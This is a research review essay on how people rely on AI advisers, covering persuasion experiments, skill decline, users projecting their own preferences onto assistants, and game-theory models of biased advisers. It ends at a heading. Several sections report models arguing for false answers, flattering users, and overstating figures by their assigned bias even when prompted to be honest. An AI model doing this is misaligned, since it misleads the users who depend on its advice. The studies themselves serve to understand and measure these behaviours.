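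Suppose a participant is 95% sure of her correct answer that there are more atoms in the observable universe than possible arrangements of chess pieces. In two of her four earlier conversations, the adviser agreed with her, and the screen then showed that she was right. In the other two, it contradicted an answer she was just as sure of, and the screen showed that she was wrong. Now it contradicts her again, with the same system prompt except that the answer it must defend is false. It might tell her that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess but only about 10^80 atoms. Both figures are reasonable estimates, but the question was about arrangements of the pieces, of which there are fewer than 10^50. If she doesn't notice the substitution, her only reason to doubt the advice is her own confidence, and she was just as confident both times the adviser proved her wrong.

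Switching would be sensible on the evidence she has. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so an adviser with a perfect record deserved more trust than their own confidence. She still over-relies under the strict definition, but she could only have found out that she was right by checking the argument.

### Why most advice never gets a score

Outside experiments, people aren't shown the right answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear and depend on many other things. Someone whose job application is rejected, for example, learns little about whether the advice on it was good. Some questions about history, politics or relationships are never settled.

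A user who feels no better a few weeks after getting personal advice can't know how she would have felt without it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The researchers could see that it had not improved people's well-being because they followed up after two to three weeks and had a comparison group.

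The woman with £10,000 to invest is in the same position. If the bank's fund loses 5% in its first year, the recommendation may have been bad or the whole market may have fallen. By the time she has enough evidence to judge the assistant, she may have followed its advice on many other things.

People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people estimated the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant. People have no such clue when a question has two plausible answers, and a chatbot can supply a fluent argument for either.

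Participants in the experiment also couldn't judge an adviser by how often it disagreed with them, as people often can in daily life. They were wrong about half of the questions they discussed, and every adviser contradicted them equally often. Someone who asks about her own field may be right 90% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong would then contradict her 90% of the time, while one that is always right would contradict her 10% of the time. The result without feedback therefore applies mainly to subjects on which users can't judge the answers themselves.

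Some evidence also suggests that people become more resistant with experience. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's influence on quiz takers declined over repeated interactions, while that of human persuaders did not.

### True claims, confidence and flattery

Jones and colleagues found that true claims were only somewhat easier to defend than false ones. Across the conversations in which the adviser's past record could not have affected the comparison, the models won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If the gap were much larger, people could resist bad advice without knowing anything about the adviser.

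The advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Most of this came from people who were confident and right, and who became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and people probably consult an assistant more often when they are unsure.

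Even people who rejected false claims did not come to distrust the adviser. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims that contradicted them but only 48% of the false ones. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted the bad adviser as much as the good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

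When the model complimented the participant in its first message, the odds that she would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for what she had written first. Nobody assigned the flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. It wasn't necessary for persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive though it flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Flattery is partly a product of how developers train models, so an assistant may flatter users even without any instruction to persuade them.

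Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser on those subjects. Those who said they enjoy demanding thinking were somewhat better at it.

### Human advisers and one-line hints

In the fourth experiment, some participants unknowingly had another participant as their adviser, who had the same instructions to defend an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the human's answer 65% of the time and GPT-5's 83%. GPT-5 did much better with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90% against 55%), but the difference for humans was not significant (51% against 45%).

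The humans were not experts, and they often had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such mistakes may have cancelled out the credit they earned by being right. The comparison is therefore between a language model and a random stranger, and a doctor or financial adviser might do much better. In the fifth conversation, human advisers persuaded 33% of people when they argued for a falsehood and 65% when they argued for the truth, compared with 63% and 78% for GPT-5.

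The one-line hints in the third experiment named an answer without giving a reason. They persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%, so the model's arguments added a lot. Feedback changed people's trust in hints in much the same way as their trust in conversations. This suggests that people were mainly learning whether the adviser was usually right, and that rapport with the chatbot mattered less.

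### A month of judging the news with AI

Five short conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over weeks. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

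This chatbot gave good advice, since the researchers kept only the 49 items that their system had classified correctly. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points while people had the chatbot's help.

The study includes two measures of unaided skill, which gave different results. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points according to the estimated trend, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse, at least temporarily, at telling real items from fake ones. If they had only become more willing to call items real, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

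At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, the decline over the month was only 6.8 points. This decline could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The start-of-session results are the better measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since people last used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues accept that the steeper decline at the end of sessions may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point fall as a comparison with "before the study started", but the baseline was a test at the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot.

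No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could also explain some of the decline. The study does show fairly clearly that people did not get better at the task, despite three sessions with a chatbot that explained the right answers.

Rani and colleagues also sorted participants into five groups according to how their written comments changed over the month. They called 14 people, or 21%, "Dependency Developers", who moved from active judgement towards passive acceptance. One of them wrote at the end that the chatbot had checked the stories against several sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process". But the paper also quotes this remark as an example of its "Growing Skeptics", people who became more critical of the AI. The groups are evidently not clearly separated, so the 21% is a rough figure at best. A simple word count also suggests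 growing acceptance, as expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, but the chatbot was accurate enough that agreeing more often was appropriate.

### Where the two studies agree

Without feedback, practice did not teach Jones and colleagues' participants to distrust a bad adviser, or Rani and colleagues' participants to work without a good one. Neither study shows what happens when an assistant that has been mostly reliable for a month begins to mislead its user.

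The samples limit how far the findings generalise. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the only people tested without feedback were psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. None of the participants in that study were paid for right answers, whereas payment made people somewhat more careful in the film experiments. Conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. The news study lost 28 of its 105 recruits before the last session and excluded another ten for inattention. The remaining 67 all lived in the United States or Britain. The models are also older than today's, which may be more persuasive and are probably right more often.

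### Whether unaided skill declines

Experiments with a control group give better evidence that help from AI can leave people less able to work alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with the control group, students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice math problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that would give the solution on request. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, people who had used it did worse and gave up more readily.

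Other studies are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. However, weaker solvers may have asked more often. A study of colonoscopies found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no random assignment, so something else may have changed in the meantime.

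*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this evidence and warns that the evidence doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI help brought immediate benefits and no later decline. In most of these studies, people were learning something new. A student who skips practice fails to gain a skill, which is different from an expert losing one.

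Either way, she has less knowledge of her own to check the assistant's answer against. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who already knew the right answer and were sure of it best resisted false advice. If long use of an accurate assistant leaves fewer people with that knowledge and confidence, they will find it harder to catch its rare errors and any advice that serves someone else's interests.

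## Predicting the assistant's choices: people expect it to choose as they would

The quiz questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments had right answers, so a user could in principle have found out that the advice was wrong. But how much of their savings people should risk, or how much they should give away, depends on what they want. Someone who lets an assistant make such decisions needs to know how it will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people can predict this.

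### Ten decisions by people and by GPT-4o

In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions about risk, time, sharing and strategy, using tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then read the instructions that the researchers had given to a chatbot, which told it to choose for a busy user but nothing about that user's tastes. Participants predicted the chatbot's average answer to the same nine problems and a tenth, and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of it. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know which model it was. Five of the problems had these results:

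| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction of the chatbot's choice | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
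| Guess in a game won by the guess closest to two thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems that participants had faced themselves, their average prediction was much closer to people's average choice than to GPT-4o's. In eight of them, the prediction was only 8 to 20% of the way from people's choice to GPT-4o's. In the ninth, the bet with a 35% chance, people expected the chatbot to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet little more than a third as much.

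An assistant's choice can differ from the user's without being worse. In the guessing game, the winning number was about 34, so GPT-4o's guess was better than the average person's. The other problems in the table have no answer that is right for everyone. For example, a user who would give a stranger 27 tokens may not want her assistant to give away 49.

He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other models. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o mini gave the stranger 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 0. People's predictions were still closer to the human average in 22 of the 27 comparisons. All four models are old, and the prompts made them answer without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about today's assistants. But the differences between the models suggest that someone who has learned how one assistant chooses can't assume that another will choose the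 same way.

### People project their own tastes

Participants' predictions of the chatbot's choices tracked their own choices. For every 10 extra tokens a participant bet at 50% odds, she predicted on average that the chatbot would bet 4.4 more. Across the nine problems, this figure ranged from 1.5 to 4.9. It should have been zero, because the chatbot received the same instructions no matter who was predicting. He and colleagues call this self-projection. They use "anthropomorphic projection" for the separate tendency of people as a group to expect the AI to choose like the average human.

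The tenth problem, about sharing 200 tokens, appeared only in the prediction part, so participants could not simply repeat an answer they remembered. Those who had given away more in the other sharing problems still expected the chatbot to be more generous. Their bets were much less closely related to this prediction.

In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants instead of a chatbot's. They projected their own tastes slightly more strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For the bet with a 35% chance, they predicted an average of 33 tokens, and the true figure was 31. People's own choices were a poor guide to GPT-4o's, though they are some evidence of what other people choose and a reasonable first guess about a chatbot trained on human writing. Experience with AI did not seem to help, since people who used it at least two days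 a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than others.

### How projection leads people to delegate too much

He and colleagues built a mathematical model of what these errors do to a user's decision to delegate. The best action for a user is ω + θ, where ω stands for the details of the decision, such as the funds on offer, and θ for how far her taste differs from the average. The assistant knows the details but not her taste, and chooses ω + *b*, where *b* is its bias relative to the average user. She expects it to choose ω + *rb* + ρθ. Here *r* is the share of the bias that she anticipates and ρ is the share of her own taste that she projects onto the assistant. Her loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and her best action. If the bias averages out to zero over many decisions, then:

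- loss she expects from delegating = *r*² × (average of *b*²) + (1 − ρ)² × θ²
- true loss from delegating = (average of *b*²) + θ²

Since *r* and ρ lie between 0 and 1, the loss she expects from delegating is never larger than the true loss. She compares this expected loss with the effort of studying the details herself, or with the loss from choosing without studying them. Because she underestimates the loss from delegating, she delegates too often.

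Suppose the woman with £10,000 wants 20% of it in shares, while the average client wants 60%. The assistant has no bias and invests 60% for everyone. If ρ is 0.4, she expects it to move 16 points towards her own taste and invest 44%. That is 24 points more than she wants, so she expects a loss of 24² = 576. The gap is actually 40 points, so the loss is 1,600. Suppose that comparing the funds herself would take effort equivalent to a loss of 900, and that choosing without comparing them would be worse. She delegates because 576 is less than 900, but she would have compared the funds herself if she had known how the assistant would choose. If shares then fall by 30%, she loses £1,800 instead of £600.

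She was mistaken about what the assistant would choose, and she had no reason to check because she didn't see that its choice differed from hers. Nobody deceived her. The assistant made no false statement, and it had no sponsor to disclose because no bank had told it to promote a fund.

A client who wants no shares at all would be better off. She would expect the assistant to invest 36% in shares, a loss to her of 1,296, so she would compare the funds herself at the lower cost of 900. A person with more unusual tastes can therefore do better than someone with milder ones, because she realises the assistant won't suit her.

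The model also implies that improving an assistant can harm its users. Suppose that all users want the same thing and anticipate half of the assistant's bias. Suppose also that they lose 100 if they choose without study, and more if they study first. If the bias is 22, they expect to lose 11² = 121 by delegating, so they choose for themselves without study and lose 100. If developers reduce the bias to 18, users expect to lose only 9² = 81 by delegating, so they delegate and lose 18² = 324.

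These conclusions come from the model, since participants in the experiment made predictions but did not delegate anything. The model assumes that users never see and correct the assistant's choice before it takes effect.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People make a related mistake about what an AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school maths problems in August 2023. It solved 82% of them, and did about as well on problems most people fail as on those most people solve. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They also interpreted its record as they would a person's. Success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

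In a second experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and saw each time whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". Choosing the AI for everything lost people only about one right answer in 20, and Dreyfuss and Raux had set the success rates to make this mistake likely.

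The same habit can also lead to under-reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot, though most of its answers were very useful. Some of the useless answers were understandable misreadings, as if a parent had asked which car seat to buy and the chatbot had explained where to install it. Others were strange, as if it had recommended baby food instead. A separate group of parents had rated both kinds equally useless. The strange errors put more people off the chatbot. After seeing them, 39% of parents asked for a link to it instead of parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable errors.

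### Generalising from a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers call the pattern of these revisions the "human generalisation function". They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

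Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate these revisions and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight larger models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. They conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them. But at the 99% level the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the evidence for this reversal is weak.

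In one of their examples, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve a second, almost identically worded problem, but it got that one wrong.

The models in both papers are obsolete, so their error rates don't describe current models. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) avoids this problem by using scripted answers instead of a live model. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People who rated it 10 points more accurate at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the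 evidence warranted.

Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would judge an AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at others. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people also accepted the AI's output more often when they believed it was accurate, which supports the assumption in He and colleagues' model that people delegate based on what they expect.

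### Assistants that ask about preferences or remember them

GPT-4o had no information about the user it was choosing for, whereas a real assistant can ask what she wants or use a record of her past choices. Some evidence suggests that such information helps. In the auctions in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set prices cautiously by default but changed them when told to seek risk. Their choices still varied less than people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 was also more cautious than people when it had no description of a person to imitate, and that its attitude to risk varied about half as much as theirs.

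The best test so far comes from Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. In early 2026, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They then chose between 13 new pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these choices:

| What Claude knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 |
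| Her own written instructions | 71 |
| Instructions that Claude had written from her 13 earlier choices | 73 |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74 |

Two earlier choices were enough to predict people's choices as well as their written instructions did, unless the two came from the easiest pairs. People evidently found it hard to put their preferences into words, so an assistant that remembers their past choices may serve them better than one that asks what they prefer. Even with all 13 choices, Claude was wrong about a quarter of the time. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices did no better, at 75% accuracy. If people's choices were not fully consistent, no assistant could have been right every time. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

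Participants also decided whether the AI acting for them should receive their instructions or their earlier choices. Most picked the option they expected to work at least as well as the other. But among those for whom one option did work better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Personalisation brought the AI's choices closer to people's own, but people still could not reliably tell which version would match them better. He et al. expect self-projection to persist with personalised assistants, because people project their current tastes even onto their own past and future selves.

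Remembering a user's preferences can also make an assistant's choices differ from the user's in a new way. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, for 1,000 users. It favoured popular pages when it had no information about the user. It did this much less when given a profile of the user, but its choices then covered a narrower range of topics than a random selection from the user's own pages. Users would have trouble noticing this, since they liked every page it chose.

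In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, participants often wanted an AI agent to do most of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. With that control, the woman with the savings could stop the assistant from putting £6,000 in shares, as long as she had decided on £2,000 before she saw its proposal.

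## The biased adviser in game theory: what a careful user can still learn

People who project their own tastes onto an assistant do not know how its aims differ from theirs. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, a user who knows exactly how her adviser is biased and takes this fully into account. Their models show how much she can still learn. Surprisingly, they also show that she may do better by letting a mildly biased adviser decide for her than by carefully interpreting its advice.

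### Why only vague advice is credible

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced the standard model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the user can't verify. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, work through a common version of it:

1. Chance picks a state ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
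2. The adviser sees ω, but the user does not.
3. The adviser sends her any message it likes.
4. The user chooses an action *a* between 0 and 1.

The user's loss is (*a* − ω)², so she wants her action *a* to match the state ω. The adviser's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)², so it wants her action to be higher than the state by *b*. Both know *b*.

Suppose the woman with the savings should put a fraction ω of her £10,000 into shares, and the bank's assistant aims for 12 percentage points more, so *b* is 0.12. If she believed exact figures, the assistant would say 52% whenever the right figure was 40%. Knowing this, she would subtract 12 points. But then the assistant would do better to say 64%, and she would have to subtract 24. Whatever she subtracts, the assistant gains by adding more, so she can't believe any exact figure.

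She can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the assistant says "low" when the right share is below 26% and "high" when it is above, and nothing more. She then chooses the middle of the range, which is 13% after "low" and 63% after "high". If the right share is exactly 26%, the assistant wants 38%, which is 25 points away from both of her possible choices. The assistant prefers 13% if the right share is any lower and 63% if it is any higher, so it has no reason to send the wrong message. Economists call this an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

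Dividing the range at 50% would not work. She would choose 25% after "low" and 75% after "high". If the right share were 45%, the assistant would want 57%, which is closer to 75% than to 25%, so it would say "high" even though 45% is in the low half.

In general, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.12, two ranges of 0.26 and 0.74 fill the whole interval. Three would not fit, because the second and third would need to be at least 0.48 and 0.96 long. A larger bias therefore allows fewer messages, and from 0.25 upwards the user learns nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the user ignores it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the result.

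### When it is better to let the adviser decide

With no advice, the user's best choice is 0.5, and her expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, it falls to 0.26³/12 + 0.74³/12, or about 0.035. If she lets the assistant choose outright, it picks a share 12 points too high, and her expected squared error is 0.12², or about 0.014. The exact figure is slightly lower because the assistant can't put more than 100% into shares.

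Interpreting the advice carefully works less well than letting the assistant choose, because the messages are so coarse. If the right share is 30%, the careful user hears "high" and puts 63% into shares, while the assistant would have chosen 42%. If the right share is 60%, she does better, choosing 63% when the assistant would have chosen 72%. In about half of all cases she misses by more than the assistant's 12 points, sometimes by as much as 37.

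Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation and communication more generally. He found that it is better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to communicate with him, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to one's own uncertainty. In the version above, the expected losses are:

| Bias | Messages the user can believe | Loss with careful interpretation | Loss with delegation (*b*²) |
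|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation is better up to a bias of about 0.29. So someone who defers completely to an assistant she knows is biased is not necessarily over-relying on it, because she might have done worse using her own judgement.

Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the arrangement many survey participants wanted, in which an AI agent does most of the work and they keep the final say. One likely reason is that an adviser who expects a veto adjusts its proposals to avoid one, so the proposals reveal less information. A limit fixed in advance can work better. If the woman with the savings forbids the assistant to put more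 than 88% into shares and otherwise accepts its choice, her expected loss falls to about 0.012.

The case for delegation depends on several assumptions. The adviser must want only a little more in shares than the user does, not as much as possible. If the bank earns a commission on every pound in shares and cares about nothing else, its assistant will put everything into shares. Her expected loss is then 0.33, four times what it would be if she ignored the assistant. The adviser must also know everything relevant. If she will need the money next year and the assistant doesn't know this, it will invest without taking that into account. Finally, she must be unable to check the advice, because an exact figure she can verify is worth more than either option.

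It does not always matter whether a decision-maker delegates a decision to an adviser or listens to its advice and then decides. Deimen and Szalay describe a setting in which the adviser honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The decision-maker takes the advice at face value, and the outcome is the same as under delegation.

### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the game-theory model to test how honest language models are when honesty conflicts with their assigned goal. They gave the adviser's role to four older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) and four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3). In each prompt, they gave the adviser the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. They used neutral wording in some prompts, told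 the adviser to maximise its own payoff in others, and stressed accurate and honest communication in the rest. They tried 200 states with each combination of prompt and bias, and collected 39,569 messages, including those from follow-up tests. Llama broke the required format so often that they left it out of the pooled results.

A statistical program, not a person, interpreted the messages. It learned how each model's messages related to the true state, then estimated the state from them. The researchers measured how much information about the state the messages carried, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. With a bias of 0.12, the figure was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of 0.01, it was 0.96, compared with 0.53. People in earlier laboratory experiments also often revealed more than the theory predicts.

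The models' messages were informative but not truthful. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias, so for a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12 they wrote "0.52". With the smallest bias, 99.5% of the stated figures were within 0.002 of this sum. A third of those prompts stressed honesty, so the models evidently added the bias even when the prompt did so.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the exaggeration "buys the sender nothing", which is true when the receiver is a program that has learned to subtract the bias. But a user who takes 0.52 at face value does exactly what the adviser wants, and loses as much as if she had delegated the decision. Whether this kind of exaggeration is harmless therefore depends on whether the user knows about the bias.

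In a follow-up test, the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has. The reasoning models then named a correct range in 20 to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula rather than worked out the answer. The best evidence of calculation comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which named a correct range in 9 to 35% of messages even when told an impossible number of ranges.

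Being vague usually increased the models' own losses, since the program could decode their exaggerated figures anyway. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do if vagueness benefited them. The bias was also stated openly as part of a game, whereas a seller would more likely use the system prompt to tell the assistant to recommend certain products.

### When the adviser commits to a rule in advance

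In cheap talk, the adviser decides what to say after seeing the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied an adviser who, before seeing the facts, chooses a rule for what to reveal in each case and must then follow it. The receiver knows the rule and updates her beliefs correctly.

In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict, while a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. Out of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60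 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge is right equally often with or without the investigation. Without it, she can acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extended this to an AI that advises on many yes-or-no questions at once. The state is a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. The user wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible, while the AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. For example, each bit might be 1 if one of a bank's funds is worth buying and 0 if it is not. Let *R*₀ be the number of bits she expects to get right without advice. If the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, she gets at most:

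(*n* + *R*₀) / 2

The AI's advice closes at most half of the gap between what the user already knows and perfect knowledge. She can always get at least half of the bits right by guessing, so the advice can raise her score by a factor of at most 3/2.

The proof adds the AI's score to the user's. If a bit is really 1 and she guesses 1, both score a point. If it is really 0, only one of them can score, whatever she guesses. Their combined score is therefore capped, so the more the AI scores, the lower the limit on her score. The AI can guarantee itself a minimum score by showing her two possible states, the true one and one drawn at random, without saying which is which. She is then willing to guess 1 wherever either state has a 1. Any rule that is best for the AI must earn it at least that much, so the cap limits her score to at most (*n* + *R*₀) / 2.

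If the bits are independent, she gains nothing. Suppose the bank offers ten funds, each with a 30% chance of being worth buying. If she rejects them all, she judges seven correctly on average. The AI can treat each fund as the prosecutor treats each defendant and get her to buy six on average, three of them good, but she still judges seven correctly. When the bits are nearly independent, her gain is small. Stronger connections between them can help her, and Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible factor is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

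These are upper limits on the user's gain, so she may gain nothing. They apply only if the AI has committed to a rule that she knows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk describes AI advisers better, because the advisers can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a company does commit itself when it fixes a model's weights and releases it. But an operator can change the system prompt at any time without telling users, so a fixed model alone doesn't give them a known rule.

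### Competition between differently biased assistants

A user can also consult several assistants. Collina and colleagues show that competition between them can serve her almost as well as a single assistant that shares her goals completely, even if none of them comes close to doing so. The condition is that some weighted average of the assistants' goals approximates her own. More exactly, there must be weights that are not negative and add up to 1, such that

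*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*

differs from her own utility by no more than ε for every action and every state of the world. Here *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the assistants' utilities and *c* is any constant.

One example is a doctor who can consult medical assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every company that makes a relevant drug sponsors an assistant, the biases toward sponsors cancel out on average, leaving only the shared preference for better treatments.

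The same can happen with the savings. Suppose the bank's assistant aims for 12 points more in shares than is right for the user, and a building society's assistant aims for 12 points less. The average of their losses is (*a* − ω)² + 0.0144. The second term is constant, so minimising their average loss also minimises hers. But if one assistant aims for 12 points more and the other for 6 points more, every weighted average of their goals is biased towards shares. Competition therefore offers no such guarantee when all providers profit from the same mistake.

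If the condition holds, the user's utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a fully aligned assistant would give her. Collina and colleagues prove this for a user who consults all the assistants, assuming that an aligned assistant could lead her to the best action. They also prove it without that assumption for a user who compares the assistants in advance and then uses only the best one.

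If this user did worse than that in equilibrium, any one of the assistants could win her over by behaving like an aligned one. Her goal is close to an average of theirs, so the change would benefit them on average, and at least one of them would gain by making it. But in equilibrium, no assistant can gain by changing its behavior, so she cannot do worse.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is plausible. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate films under 100 variations of a prompt and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted average had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single version. In a similar test with moral judgements, where a model stood in for the human as well, the reduction was about 52%. A simple average of the film ratings was worse than the best single version, so a user can't get the benefit just by averaging the answers she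 receives. The guarantee holds even if she doesn't know the right weights, but only if she knows how each assistant behaves. The tests also used variations of one model rather than products from companies with commercial interests.

### An assistant that may be friend or foe

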